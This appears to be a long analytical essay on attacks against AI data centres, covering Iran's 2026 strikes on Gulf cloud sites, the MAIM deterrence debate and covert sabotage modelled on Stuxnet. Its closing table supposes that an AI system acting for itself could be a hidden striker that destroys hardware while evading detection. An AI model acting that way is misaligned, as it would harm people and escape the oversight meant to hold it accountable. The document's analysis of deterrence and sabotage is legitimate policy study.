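AWS says it is replacing the damaged equipment in the UAE, but for Bahrain it has promised only another update in early 2027. A second attack in Bahrain was reported in April, and Iran claimed another there in July. These repeated strikes may have discouraged AWS from returning, though Bahrain is also the smaller market. But nine months is usually too short to build a large site from nothing, so the lack of a replacement doesn't show that AWS has given up.

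### Did the Gulf stop building?

Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, argues that the attacks failed. In *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf’s Grand AI Plans* (Soliman, 2026), published in May, he writes that Iran wanted to make investors doubt the Gulf's stability, but that none of the reasons for building there had changed. Energy was still cheap. The Gulf was still close to users in South Asia, with a round trip for data of about 25 to 40 milliseconds, compared with 150 to 200 for the American east coast. Most importantly, much of the money comes from governments that regard AI as their future after oil and can wait decades for a return.

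Soliman goes further and suggests that threats can make a state invest more. His examples include the growth of Ukraine's arms industry under Russian bombardment and of Taiwan's chip industry under the threat of a Chinese invasion. The comparisons are somewhat weak. Ukraine needs weapons because it is being bombed, whereas a data centre full of AI chips does much less to protect Abu Dhabi. China has never carried out its threat against Taiwan's factories.

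He also thinks the Gulf can defend its data centres. By his figures, Iran had fired 2,201 ballistic missiles and 5,208 drones by 6 May, and only about 5 percent got through, though that still meant 403 impacts. Georgia Tech counts four strikes on data centres up to early April, and those were enough to do lasting damage. A high interception rate may therefore protect a country fairly well but still leave the owner of a particular data centre worried.

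Soliman's case is weaker for the American cloud companies. He concedes that they answer to shareholders who dislike damaged buildings and long outages, that most had said little about their plans, and that some were waiting to see how the war ended. But he argues that Gulf governments often supply the capital, so the companies have much less to lose. Private investors' reluctance to pay for rebuilding would therefore matter less in the Gulf than elsewhere.

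Other analysts were gloomier. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, whom Kahn quotes, expects attacks on data centres to become more common in the Middle East and elsewhere. RUSI points out that the drones damaged the Gulf's reputation as a neutral and peaceful place to invest, though it warns against hasty conclusions. Daniel Benaim, a former American official who works at the same institute as Soliman, called the war an "economic earthquake" for states that had marketed themselves as safe havens.

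Soliman wrote before the fighting resumed in July and before AWS gave up on restoring its operations in Bahrain. He also relied partly on conversations with Gulf officials, who were unlikely to admit they were frightened. Their actions afterwards are better evidence than what they told him.

In September Reuters reported that the UAE was revising its plans for a 5-gigawatt AI campus, of which Stargate UAE is the first phase. The story, which the Straits Times published as *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, cites six unnamed people. The UAE will probably build a network of data centres around the country instead of one campus. Officials were also considering air defences, blast-resistant concrete and underground halls. G42 said work was progressing as planned, and Reuters couldn't determine how the changes would affect the cost or the schedule.

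The Iranian press presented this as a victory. Tehran Times' *Iranian strikes force UAE to dismantle plans for its AI mega-campus* described the UAE as abandoning its original design. That is probably right, but Reuters described a change in where and how the UAE would build, not a decision to stop. Like Iraq after 1981, the UAE responded to the danger of another strike by dispersing and fortifying its facilities, though it had no need to hide what it was doing. Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*, reports that dispersal raises costs and reduces performance. In terms of the target's bet, the UAE accepted a higher K and a lower V in return for a lower s, the chance that a strike succeeds.

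| Site or project | Latest reported position |
|---|---|
| AWS in Bahrain | Unavailable since April; next update due in early 2027 |
| AWS in the UAE, worst-hit zone | Access not restorable; AWS replacing equipment in the country |
| AWS in the UAE, other two zones | Recovery still under way in September |
| Stargate UAE, 1 gigawatt | Going ahead with added protection; progress unclear in October |
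| Remaining 4 gigawatts of the UAE campus | Probably dispersed, with some halls underground |
| Brookfield and Qatar's $20 billion partnership | Brookfield had confirmed by May that it would go ahead |

None of the owners in the table has announced a cancellation. News from November points the same way, but it is weak evidence. Lee (2026), in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*, reports new agreements between OpenAI and Abu Dhabi, and talks in which Gulf funds might invest in OpenAI. Such an investment is easier to arrange than American investment in buildings within range of Iran. Google, Microsoft and Oracle sent representatives to a data-centre conference in Abu Dhabi, where AWS's chief technologist gave a speech. Khaleej Times' *UAE's AI build-out depends on a united approach* (2026) quotes the UAE's head of cyber security, who says designers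 must secure data centres "from the first design drawing". Attending a conference doesn't commit a company to building anything, but these companies evidently haven't given up on the market.

### What the war hides

These attacks happened during a war, which limits how well they can predict the outcome of a strike on the world's AI hardware. Iran's claim in March can't have brought much extra retaliation, because the United States and Israel were already bombing Iran and knew who was attacking the Gulf. On 11 March a missile, apparently American or Israeli, hit a data centre in Tehran belonging to the state-run Bank Sepah. The strike may have been a reprisal for the attacks on Amazon, or just another part of a long campaign. A state that claimed a strike in peacetime would be taking a much larger risk.

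The war also makes it hard to tell what frightened investors. Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, through which much of the world's oil passes, and hit airports and hotels. A company that postponed a data centre in Bahrain might have done so even if drones hadn't hit any data centres.

Iran also didn't set out to halt AI development. Soliman and RUSI both think it wanted to scare investment away from the Gulf. The two aims overlap, but none of the Iranian threats described here included a demand to stop building. The continued construction shows that a government with a great deal invested in AI can keep building after a real attack and under repeated public threats, but it doesn't show that a demand to stop would fail.

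The damaged sites mattered much less to Amazon than Stargate UAE does to the Emirati government. They ran banking, payments and delivery apps for the region, and Amazon could help its customers move to data centres in other countries. If a strike destroyed most of the world's AI hardware, customers would have few other data centres to move to, and the owners would have a much stronger reason to rebuild.

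## Would a claimed threat hold against nuclear-armed states racing to build AI?

The Gulf states that Iran attacked have no nuclear weapons and are not close to building superintelligence. A ban on rebuilding would have to hold mainly against the United States and China, which have nuclear weapons and are competing to lead in AI. The most developed proposal for threatening AI projects in such states is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang put forward in 2025. They were considering threats made before any strike, so not all of the debate about MAIM applies after a strike has destroyed AI hardware.

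### The ladder of threats

MAIM is based on the fear that one state will get superintelligence alone. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that such a state could quickly develop weapons that overwhelm its rivals' defenses, perhaps even their nuclear arsenals. Its rivals could not trust a promise not to use those weapons, so they would rather sabotage the project than wait.

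The main trigger for sabotage is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research entirely by themselves. Hendrycks gives the example of thousands of AIs designing their successors. Such a project could turn a lead of a few months into one that nobody can close. Its makers could also lose control of it, which gives even their allies a reason to object.

*Refining MAIM* (2025), a critique from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes the responses as a ladder, from covert sabotage through overt cyberattacks and physical attacks to broader hostilities that threaten things unrelated to AI. Near the top, the threat changes from denial to punishment.

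Hendrycks and Khoja want states to make the ladder known in advance. A rival that knows which kinds of AI work alarm others most can choose safer kinds, or back down after a small attack instead of a large one. If it ignores the warnings and fortifies its sites, it reveals its intentions and spends money it could have used for research. MIRI adds that a ladder suits an attacker that isn't sure the milder methods work, since it can try them before harsher ones.

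Under MAIM, a state threatens to act first, whereas in nuclear deterrence it threatens to retaliate after an attack. In September 2025, after one short war with Iran, Hendrycks and Khoja compared MAIM to American action against the country's nuclear programme. Fourteen months later, the United States had fought Iran again and was still threatening to bomb Pickaxe Mountain, so the comparison is now less encouraging.

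### An open threat with secret attacks

Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM "doesn't depend on attribution", because the risk of sabotage can deter a state whether or not it can identify the saboteur. This is right for deterrence by denial, since a government that expects its training runs to fail has less reason to pay for them, even if it never learns who sabotaged them.

But they also want early attacks to serve as a warning that a rival has crossed a line and that worse will follow, and they want the threat to help persuade the rival to accept inspections. A government that blames a failed training run on a software bug won't know it has been warned. If it recognises sabotage but doesn't know who did it, it won't know whose inspectors to admit.

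MAIM partly avoids this problem because the threat comes before the attack. Suppose China has publicly threatened to sabotage any American AI project that crosses a certain line. If a project crosses it and then fails mysteriously, Washington will have good reason to suspect China, even if China denies responsibility. MAIM therefore requires a public threat, but the strikes themselves can go unclaimed. A striker that destroys the world's AI hardware without warning has to make its threat openly afterwards, which also identifies it as the attacker.

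### Where to draw the line

MIRI's main objection is that fully automated AI research makes a poor red line. A state that has reached it may be very close to an overwhelming advantage, which leaves its rivals little time to notice, decide and attack. States also approach the line gradually, which strategists call salami slicing. Each new model does a little more of the research, and no single step looks like a reason for war. Drawing the line earlier, at the ability to automate research, has problems too. A company that trains a better programming model probably gets a better AI researcher as well, even if it didn't intend to. Developers can't reliably predict what a model will be able to do, and they often make it more capable after training.

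MIRI also finds the plan circular. A state would threaten sabotage to get inspections, but without inspections it can't tell when to carry out the threat.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most projections a recursion takes months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave rivals time to disrupt it. They also deny that deterrence needs a precise line. American generals have indicated that they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear force, but haven't said exactly what would count. No cyberattack has taken down the American power grid. Governments could begin with a vague line and clarify it by talking to each other.

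The power grid is only a loose comparison. Both sides would notice a blackout, so the only uncertainty is how bad it would have to be to draw a nuclear response. With AI research, two governments could disagree about whether anything had happened. In his AI Frontiers essay on observability, Jason Ross Arnold raises a similar worry about watching a rival's progress from outside. Also, nobody knows whether fear of a nuclear response is what has protected the grid. The reply about timing is better, but it depends on how fast AI can improve itself, which deterrence theory can't settle.

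MIRI's remedy is to draw the line much earlier, at advanced chip factories or large concentrations of AI compute. Others could check whether a state had crossed that line, but it would also forbid a great deal of harmless AI. It is also close to what a striker would demand to prevent rebuilding.

### Whether sabotage would be enough

MIRI doubts that sabotage could stop a determined state. Developers watch a model's performance closely during training, so they might well notice tampering and return to an earlier saved version. According to MIRI, even Stuxnet probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have. AI hardware would be a harder target because it varies in design and belongs to different companies, and an operator who saw an attack spreading could switch off the power. In the war games that MIRI's author has encountered, the United States and China commonly sabotage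 each other's AI projects. He has seen this slow the projects but not halt them, though he admits that the sample is small.

Wildeford and Delaney add in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that a state can rebuild destroyed data centres, move its training elsewhere or go underground.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that frontier AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in buildings too large and hot to bury easily. Security at most AI companies is very lax, and powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Protecting everything would take resources away from the race. They also argue that MAIM only has to work for some years, until states can move to a more stable arrangement with verification. The simulated strikes described earlier suggest that a delay of this length is possible, but mainly if the attacker also stops chip production or keeps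 striking.

Another objection applies even if sabotage always works. Hendrycks and Khoja quote it from *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND Corporation commentary by Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025). A state loses about as much by halting its programme as by having rivals destroy it, so it may decide that it might as well continue.

Hendrycks and Khoja respond that the threats would still do some good. The state would have to spend money on protection, and might avoid the methods most likely to provoke an attack. MAIM would then slow a race that it had failed to deter, though they doubt that any state would race at all costs. A stronger reply is that a state loses less by giving up a superintelligence project than by being struck, because it can keep its other data centres, which a strike might not spare.

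### Whether the threat would lead to war

Wildeford and Delaney worry mainly that the target can deter the sabotage. They also cite America's 2018 warning that it might respond to a cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and they think a missile strike on a data centre would be even more provocative. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. The United States could encourage this preference by committing to massive retaliation, fortifying its AI projects and hiding their progress. Wildeford and Delaney call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without well-coordinated red lines. They also expect that a president who negotiated under a Chinese threat would appear to be giving in to blackmail.

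*Against racing to AGI* warns that the danger could grow as AI projects become more secure. If cyberattacks and covert sabotage stopped working, missiles would be the only threat left. A government might then fire at the wrong data centre because its rival had started hiding its work. MAIM also works only if key decision-makers already believe in it, and in nuclear history there has always been someone who didn't get the message.

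Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these dangers come from the race itself. In their view, a state that seeks total dominance is the aggressor, and a rival that sabotages it is defending itself. Without MAIM, a country such as Russia, which has a weak AI industry, might turn to preventive war if it saw no other way to stop the leaders. They expect attitudes to change as governments understand the stakes, and point out that nuclear deterrence would have sounded absurd to many people in 1930. *Against racing to AGI* accepts that a race would also raise the risk of nuclear war, but leaves open whether racing or deterrence would raise it more.

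All this may show that MAIM didn't create the tension, but it doesn't show that a leader would carry out the threat against a state that had promised nuclear retaliation. A commenter defending MAIM under Wildeford and Delaney's article conceded much of the point, calling such a promise "effective hardening" and a plausible, though destabilising, option. Doubt that a leader would follow through is probably the most damaging objection, because it applies even if the line is clear and the sabotage works.

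Some later writers have looked for ways to survive an attack or avoid provoking one. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to deter conflict over AI by making its AI industry more resilient. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war. Mueller and Mazarr both worked on the earlier RAND commentary. The argument over MAIM isn't settled, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) still refers readers to both sides. But the interest in resilience should discourage a striker, because an industry that can survive one attack can probably recover from a second.

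### Before and after a first strike

The debate is mostly about states that still have their data centres. A state that has been struck has lost its data centres, wants revenge and knows that somebody was willing to attack. These differences make nearly every objection stronger or weaker.

| Objection | Before any strike | After a strike |
|---|---|---|
| The red line is unclear | Serious if the line is automated research | Weaker, because factories and large sites are visible |
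| The target may move too fast to stop | Serious | Weaker, because it has to rebuild first |
| The threat may be a bluff | Serious | Weaker, though a second attack may be harder |
| Governments may not understand the threat | Serious | Mostly gone |
| The target may retaliate | Serious | Stronger, because it has a loss to avenge |
| Obeying looks like giving in to blackmail | Serious | Stronger |
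| Obeying costs about as much as being struck | Partly true | Closer to the truth under a total ban |

A numerical example shows how much the last row matters. Suppose a state's AI hardware is worth 100 for ordinary uses, such as answering customers' questions, and another 100 if the state also uses it to race for superintelligence. As in the earlier examples, rebuilding the hardware costs 20, and a strike does 40 of further harm. Assume that any strike would destroy all the hardware, whatever it was used for.

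Before any strike, a state that obeys a demand to stop racing keeps 100. A state that races ends up with 200 if nobody strikes and loses 40 if somebody does, so it should obey if the chance of a successful strike is at least 42 percent. After a strike followed by a total ban, a state that obeys has nothing, so obeying is the better choice only if a second strike looks at least 75 percent likely to succeed. If the state also expects to lose 30 because the striker will exploit its weakness, that threshold rises to 88 percent.

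The difference arises because the first strike destroyed what the target had to lose. Schelling's advice to keep the power to hurt in reserve applies here. The striker could regain some leverage by letting the target rebuild for ordinary uses and forbidding only the race. The required chance would then fall back to 42 percent, because the target would again have something it could keep by obeying. But the striker can't enforce a rule about use without the target's cooperation.

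A claimed strike also changes the risk of retaliation. A nuclear power's promise to retaliate may be a bluff, but after a claimed strike its leaders have to decide whether to keep it, with an angry public watching. If they retaliate, the two states are at war, and a threat about future data centres hardly matters. If they don't, the striker's next threat becomes more believable because the victim has shown how much it will tolerate, but that doesn't make such restraint likely.

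The obvious reprisal is to destroy the striker's own data centres. This would hurt a striker that wanted to win the race, and might keep the fight confined to AI. But a striker that wanted nobody to have AI hardware would lose little it valued. The victims would then have to hit something else to hurt the striker, and the conflict could spread faster.

A striker would also find it harder to plead self-defence. Hendrycks and Khoja justify sabotage as a response to one state's bid for dominance, but an attack on the world's hardware would hit many states that had made no such bid. A striker that kept its own data centres would look as if it were seeking dominance itself.

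### When states have agreed to the limit

States could instead use force to back a limit they had already accepted. According to MIRI, Yudkowsky proposed this in *Time* in 2023, calling for an international moratorium on frontier AI with signatories willing to "destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". The draft agreement by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues fits the arithmetic above because it would leave each state with a large AI industry it could lose by cheating.

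Prior consent makes the demand easier to obey. The states would have negotiated the definitions together, the limit would also bind the states enforcing it, and a government that complied could say it was keeping a treaty.

Detection would be easier too, because members could agree to inspections and to checks on where chips are. Nobody would have to threaten an attack to get inspectors in, which removes the circularity that MIRI found in MAIM. Hendrycks and Khoja think the threats would still have to come first, because states won't hurry to set up verification without a strong reason. They may be right, but a state that had signed under threat would have less reason to regard the agreement as its own, and MIRI warns that others would have to check very carefully whatever that state disclosed.

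Consent also helps assure states that they won't be struck if they comply. A single striker can change its demands or decide alone that somebody has cheated, whereas members of an agreement would have written terms to appeal to and could require several governments to confirm a violation. Enforcement would be slower and less certain as a result.

A simple game in *Against racing to AGI* shows how much less states might have to accomplish by force. Two states each get 3 points if neither races and 1 point if both do. If only one races, the other gets 0 and the racer still gets only 3, because the added dangers and the doubtful prize cancel its advantage. Only the order of the numbers matters. The paper concludes that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. However, a state that races never does worse in this game than one that holds back, and it does better if its rival races, so any doubt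 about whether the rival will hold back is a reason to race.

A penalty could change this by making racing alone worse than mutual restraint. A state would then hold back if it was confident enough that its rival would too. The penalty wouldn't have to outweigh the full value of AI, as a threat against all rebuilding might. But it would have to be much harsher for a government that still believed superintelligence would let it dominate the world, because that government would value racing alone much more highly. *Against racing to AGI* finds few concrete proposals for enforcement and suggests severe economic sanctions as a starting point.

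A nuclear power that signed an agreement could still change its mind and leave, and it could threaten nuclear retaliation for an airstrike just as it could have before signing. The Cold War's arms treaties let either superpower withdraw, and none of them gave one side the right to bomb the other's missile factories. If the United States or China broke a limit on AI, the most likely penalties would be sanctions and the other country no longer keeping to the limit.

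Airstrikes are easier to imagine against weaker states. In MIRI's summary of Yudkowsky's proposal, the rogue data centre belongs to a country that is outside the agreement and never consented to its limit. That country would face much the same demand as it would from a single striker, but from a larger group whose members it could identify and negotiate with.

### What Washington and Beijing are discussing

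The talks between the United States and China in late 2026 were far from an agreement of this kind. Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington in September, and *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. The two governments did announce a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are nearly identical except that the White House uses "super intelligence" and Beijing uses "AI".

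On 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in major military decisions involving AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the meeting included this. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

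None of these announcements mentions a limit on AI compute or a penalty for exceeding one. Trump told the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. The Commerce Department had just tightened its rules on remote access to advanced chips, which China opposed, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). These controls restrict China's hardware but not America's. Bessent said American companies needed to keep their lead.

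MIRI asked in 2025 why states weren't already going beyond export controls and using threats or sabotage to stop each other's AI progress. Perhaps their leaders don't yet think a rival's AI threatens their survival. In Shenzhen, Trump called AI "almost completely good". If he believes that, he has little reason to threaten a war over Chinese data centres or to accept a limit on American ones. But summit statements wouldn't mention secret preparations, and Hendrycks and Khoja think military cyber units would prepare attacks on rivals' data centres even when the stakes were low.

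The incident channel could be useful sooner than any limit. If an unclaimed strike left Washington and Beijing suspecting each other, they could use the channel to compare evidence before either retaliated, though each would still have to decide whether to believe the other's denial.

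## Could a hidden striker keep AI hardware from coming back?

A striker that couldn't survive retaliation might try to stay unidentified permanently. It could keep destroying whatever people rebuilt, let them infer a rule from its targets, or send an unsigned demand.

### Destruction without a threat

The best-documented campaign of hidden sabotage used Stuxnet, software that damaged Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz. Up to a tenth of the plant's centrifuges might have failed anyway. According to Vićić, Davis and Mehta (2025), in *Clandestine Distortion and Sanctions*, the failure rate rose to perhaps more than a fifth, and Iran fired nuclear scientists over failures it couldn't explain. The attackers deliberately did the damage slowly. One participant later said the Iranians would have worked out what had happened if everything had broken at once. The attackers had set the software to delete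 itself in 2012, but it spread outside Iran by mistake, and security experts in Belarus found it in 2010.

*A Fierce Domain*, a history of cyber conflict, says that Stuxnet made nearly 1,000 of 9,000 Iranian centrifuges unusable. Vićić and colleagues estimate that the interruption lasted less than a year. *Bytes, Bombs, and Spies* (2018) notes that many people credit Stuxnet with slowing Iran's progress towards a bomb, but specialists disagree about how much it achieved.

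Barzashka (2013), in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, is the most sceptical. She finds the evidence that Stuxnet did damage circumstantial and thinks the attack may even have helped Iran. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Did Stuxnet help rather than hinder Iran's nuclear program?*, she argues that Iran became more careful about protecting its plants, while the rest of the world thought the programme had suffered a major setback and left it to progress quietly. Jon Lindsay, quoted by the Cato Institute, allows only that Stuxnet may have temporarily slowed the rate of enrichment. By contrast, The Christian Science Monitor's *The troubling Stuxnet effect* argues that the delay gave diplomats time to reach the 2015 nuclear deal.

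The assessments of Stuxnet partly measure different things. The Cato Institute notes that Iran's stock of low-enriched uranium grew from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 in 2013. But a stock grows as long as the plant produces anything, so this doesn't show that Stuxnet failed. *Sand in the gears* (Rovner, Cormac and Maschmeyer, 2025) found that output rose while the software was at work. That is stronger evidence of failure, although output might have risen faster without Stuxnet. A report quoted in the newspaper Dawn found that Stuxnet delayed the centrifuge programme in 2010 and slowed its expansion, but didn't delay the build-up of uranium. This middle view seems about right to me.

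A similar loss would matter even less to AI hardware, because the stock of chips grows so fast. Suppose a hidden striker destroyed a tenth of the world's AI chips every month while the factories kept running. If production grows at rate g and the striker destroys chips at rate δ, the stock settles at g/(g + δ) of its undamaged size. With 2.5-fold yearly growth, g is 0.92 and δ is 1.26, so the world would have 42 percent of the chips it would otherwise have had. That is a lasting delay of about 11 months. To hold the world two and a half years behind, the striker would have to destroy half of all chips every month. (If production grew only 1.5-fold a year, a tenth a month would be enough for a delay of three and a half years.)

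### How secrecy wears out

Each attack gives investigators another chance to identify the striker. If each attack exposes the striker with probability x, independently of the others, the striker is still hidden after n attacks with probability (1 − x)^n.

| Risk per attack | Hidden after 7 attacks | After 12 | After 22 | After 36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 87% | 78% | 64% | 48% |
| 5% | 70% | 54% | 32% | 16% |
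| 10% | 48% | 28% | 10% | 2% |
| 20% | 21% | 7% | 1% | Under 0.1% |

If each attack carried a 10 percent risk of exposure, a striker that attacked monthly would probably be exposed within seven months and would have about a 2 percent chance of staying hidden for three years.

The risks of exposure probably aren't independent, because discovering one attack helps investigators discover others. *Crisis of Secrecy* (de Buchet, 2025) gives the example of Russian military intelligence, which issued its operatives consecutively numbered passports for nearly a decade. If the risk of exposure began at 10 percent and rose by one point with each attack, the chance of remaining hidden would fall to 38 percent after seven attacks and below 1 percent after 22. Exposure needn't bring immediate retaliation, as Syria's restraint after Al Kibar shows, but an exposed striker would be relying on its victims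 to hold back.

The striker could lower the risk of discovery by doing less. Rovner and colleagues describe a trade-off between secrecy and scale, since an operation large enough to matter is likely to be discovered. A hidden striker would do best if its first strike had also destroyed the chip factories, because it would then have few targets to hit, with years between them. With one attack a year and a 10 percent risk of discovery each time, it would have a roughly even chance of staying hidden for six or seven years. But every government and chipmaker would be guarding those few buildings, so the risk per attack would probably be much higher.

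Victims also adapt. Rovner and colleagues think sabotage works better in peacetime than in a crisis, when defenders are alert and have begun to build in spare capacity. After Stuxnet, Iran was quick to suspect sabotage. When a fire broke out at Natanz in 2020, it accused Israel at once, and the Israeli defence minister replied that not every event in Iran was necessarily related to Israel. According to Vićić and colleagues, after a blackout hit the plant in 2021, during talks with the United States, Iran's foreign minister told lawmakers that "this cowardly act will strengthen our position in the talks", and that Natanz could now be filled with machines several times as productive as the old ones. The unclaimed sabotage may have delayed the programme, but it also pushed it into places much harder to hit, such as the tunnels at Pickaxe Mountain.

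### Making failure look like bad luck

Vićić and colleagues describe another way hidden sabotage could make a state give up. In their model, a state doesn't know its project's true chance of success, b, and estimates it from how well the work is going. The estimate is correct if nobody interferes, but sabotage lowers it to b/(1 + γ). The state gives up if the prize, worth V, no longer seems to justify the cost S of carrying on.

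What the state believes about sabotage matters a great deal. Let p be the probability it gives to nobody being capable of interfering. A sabotaged state then gives up whenever b is below

(S/V) / (p/(1 + γ) + 1 − p).

Suppose the cost is 30 percent of the prize and sabotage makes the project look half as promising as it is (γ = 1). Without sabotage, the state would abandon any project with less than a 30 percent chance of success. If it is 90 percent sure that nobody is interfering, sabotage raises that threshold to 55 percent. If it is only 10 percent sure, sabotage raises the threshold to just 32 percent, so the saboteur gains almost nothing. By then the saboteur can't easily stop, because the state has learned to blame its failures on sabotage. If the sabotage ended, the state would become overconfident and even harder to discourage.

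In the paper, S is the cost of sanctions, but it could stand for any cost that the state could save by giving up. The price of a data centre is one such cost, so a hidden saboteur might discourage builders without threatening them.

The historical evidence for this is suggestive at best. Iran became more willing to negotiate while it was still blaming its own engineers. But it also came under much harsher sanctions from 2010 and elected a new president in 2013, and Vićić and colleagues admit that nobody can know what would have happened otherwise. They contrast Iran with North Korea, whose leader reportedly suspected American sabotage of his missiles, though it isn't certain there was any. He ordered an investigation and went on celebrating his scientists.

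The method would be nearly useless after a strike on the world's AI hardware. Everyone would know that a capable attacker existed, so p would be close to zero, and builders would blame sabotage for each burned-out server.

### Learning a rule from the ruins

A hidden striker might not need to state a demand if builders could infer one from its targets. Vićić and colleagues describe a working paper by the political scientist Michael Joseph in which a state can't tell which of several possible attackers is responsible. If attacks consistently follow one kind of behaviour, the state learns to avoid that behaviour.

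Russia may be attempting something similar in Europe. *Tacit Coercion and Its Dilemmas* (Troitskiy, 2026) interprets the sabotage of Baltic undersea cables as a series of deniable warnings, which Western governments can play down in public while privately recognising the pattern. They can then change course without appearing to give in. Rovner and colleagues find, however, that such sabotage hasn't reduced Western support for Ukraine, because attacks small enough to deny do the victims too little harm. The Europeans also have a good idea of who is warning them and why, but the victims of a hidden striker would not.

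Schelling's idea of tacit bargaining is that opponents who can't talk to each other can still settle on a limit if it is conspicuous enough for each to expect the other to see it. In the Korean War, neither side used nuclear weapons, although they never agreed not to. Anyone can recognise "no nuclear weapons" as a limit without discussion, which isn't true of "only small ones, and only at sea". Builders could therefore learn "no AI data centres" from a hidden striker much more easily than "no training runs above 10^26 FLOP". But the cruder rule forbids more, so governments would have more to gain by breaking it.

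Builders would also have to distinguish the rule from coincidence. If there are ten irrelevant features, each found at half of all sites, then after n attacks the damaged sites will all match on an average of 10/2^(n−1) of them by chance. That is about one feature after four attacks and 0.16 after seven, so seven attacks would usually be enough to rule out coincidences. By then, if each attack carries a 10 percent risk of exposure, the striker is slightly more likely than not to have been exposed.

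Real data centres would be harder to learn from because their features tend to occur together. Most of the largest belong to a few American companies and use chips from the same supplier. If seven of them burned, the US government could conclude that the striker objected to large data centres, to those companies or to the United States. Pischedda and colleagues found that angry victims tend to be overconfident about who attacked them, and they might be overconfident about the motive too.

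Governments can also learn the rule from the sites that survive, but only if the striker is reliable. Suppose a government thinks there is an even chance that the rule forbids a certain kind of site. If the striker hits 70 percent of forbidden sites within a year, and two such sites survive the year, the chance that they are forbidden falls to 8 percent. If it hits only 20 percent, about ten sites would have to survive to reassure the government as much. Governments will therefore take longer to learn the rule if the striker attacks rarely to protect its identity.

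Accidents would make the lesson even less clear. Blagden warns that people may mistake ordinary failures of complex computer systems for attacks. If a fire destroyed a permitted data centre, its owners might mistake the fire for a strike and decide that obeying the rule gave no protection, and an unknown striker couldn't easily correct them.

### An unsigned ultimatum

Writing the rule down would remove much of this confusion, provided the recipients could tell that the message came from the striker. During the conflict in Northern Ireland, the IRA often telephoned bomb warnings to newsrooms and other organisations, using code words that the police recognised. The code words let the police tell a real warning from a hoax without knowing who the caller was. In April 1997, coded warnings emptied a racecourse and forced the organisers to postpone the Grand National, Britain's most famous horse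 race, although no bomb went off.

But a code word doesn't make a message accurate. In August 1998 the Real IRA, a splinter group, gave coded warnings before its bomb exploded in Omagh, but they were misleading about the bomb's location, and 29 people died. The comparison with a hidden striker is also imperfect, because only the caller was anonymous, while everybody knew what the IRA was and what it wanted.

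Ransomware gangs are a closer comparison. They lock a victim's files and demand money, and many victims pay without learning who the criminals are. A gang can prove that it holds the key by unlocking a few files, and Vićić and colleagues note that the attack itself makes the threat and the condition clear. A striker can't restore a burned data centre as proof, but it might describe a detail of the attack that only the attacker and the investigators could know. War on the Rocks mentions that attackers can leave signatures, and a striker could use one to connect later messages to the first. It would then have a continuing identity, and even a reputation, without giving its legal name.

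A hidden striker's reputation for sparing compliant states would be fragile. In 2024 the American payments company Change Healthcare suffered a ransomware attack, and its owner paid $22 million to a gang called BlackCat. The gang kept the money and disappeared. Another group then said it still had the stolen data and demanded more money. Gangs usually have a commercial reason to keep their promises, since future victims won't pay if earlier ones got nothing, but an anonymous gang can abandon its name when a single payment is large enough. A hidden striker could likewise break its promise to compliant states once they were weak.

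Impostors would be a problem even if every message carried a reliable signature, because a signature can't prove that the striker didn't carry out a particular attack. Any state that wanted to damage a rival could destroy one of the rival's permitted data centres and let the unknown striker take the blame. The striker could deny the attack, but the rival would have little reason to believe the denial. When a government weighed complying against rebuilding, the expected harm from complying would therefore include attacks by anyone who could pass them off as the striker's.

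Enforcing a detailed rule would also require the striker to exchange many messages with governments. They would want to ask about hospitals, older chips and half-finished buildings, and each answer would give investigators more to trace. Even if each message carried only a 2 percent risk of exposure, the striker would more likely than not be exposed after 36 messages.

Finally, a striker that spared its own hardware would give investigators the kind of circumstantial evidence that Joseph and Malis describe. Suppose investigators begin with twenty equally likely suspects, and an innocent one has a 5 percent chance of coming through a strike unharmed. A suspect that comes through unharmed then has a 51 percent chance of being guilty, before investigators consider what happened to the others. If the same suspect also escapes a second, independent strike, that chance rises to 95 percent. The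 striker could avoid leaving this evidence by destroying its own hardware too.

### A state, a company or an AI system

The hidden party could be a state, a company or, in some scenarios, an AI system acting for itself.

| Hidden party | What would help it | What might expose it | Why victims would doubt its promises |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | Military reserves for further strikes | Officials who talk; its own surviving hardware | A new government may want something else |
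| Company | Fewer people who need to know | Employees, police searches, its own surviving hardware | It may only want to remove competitors |
| AI system | No staff to confess | The machines it runs on | Nobody knows how to judge its intentions |

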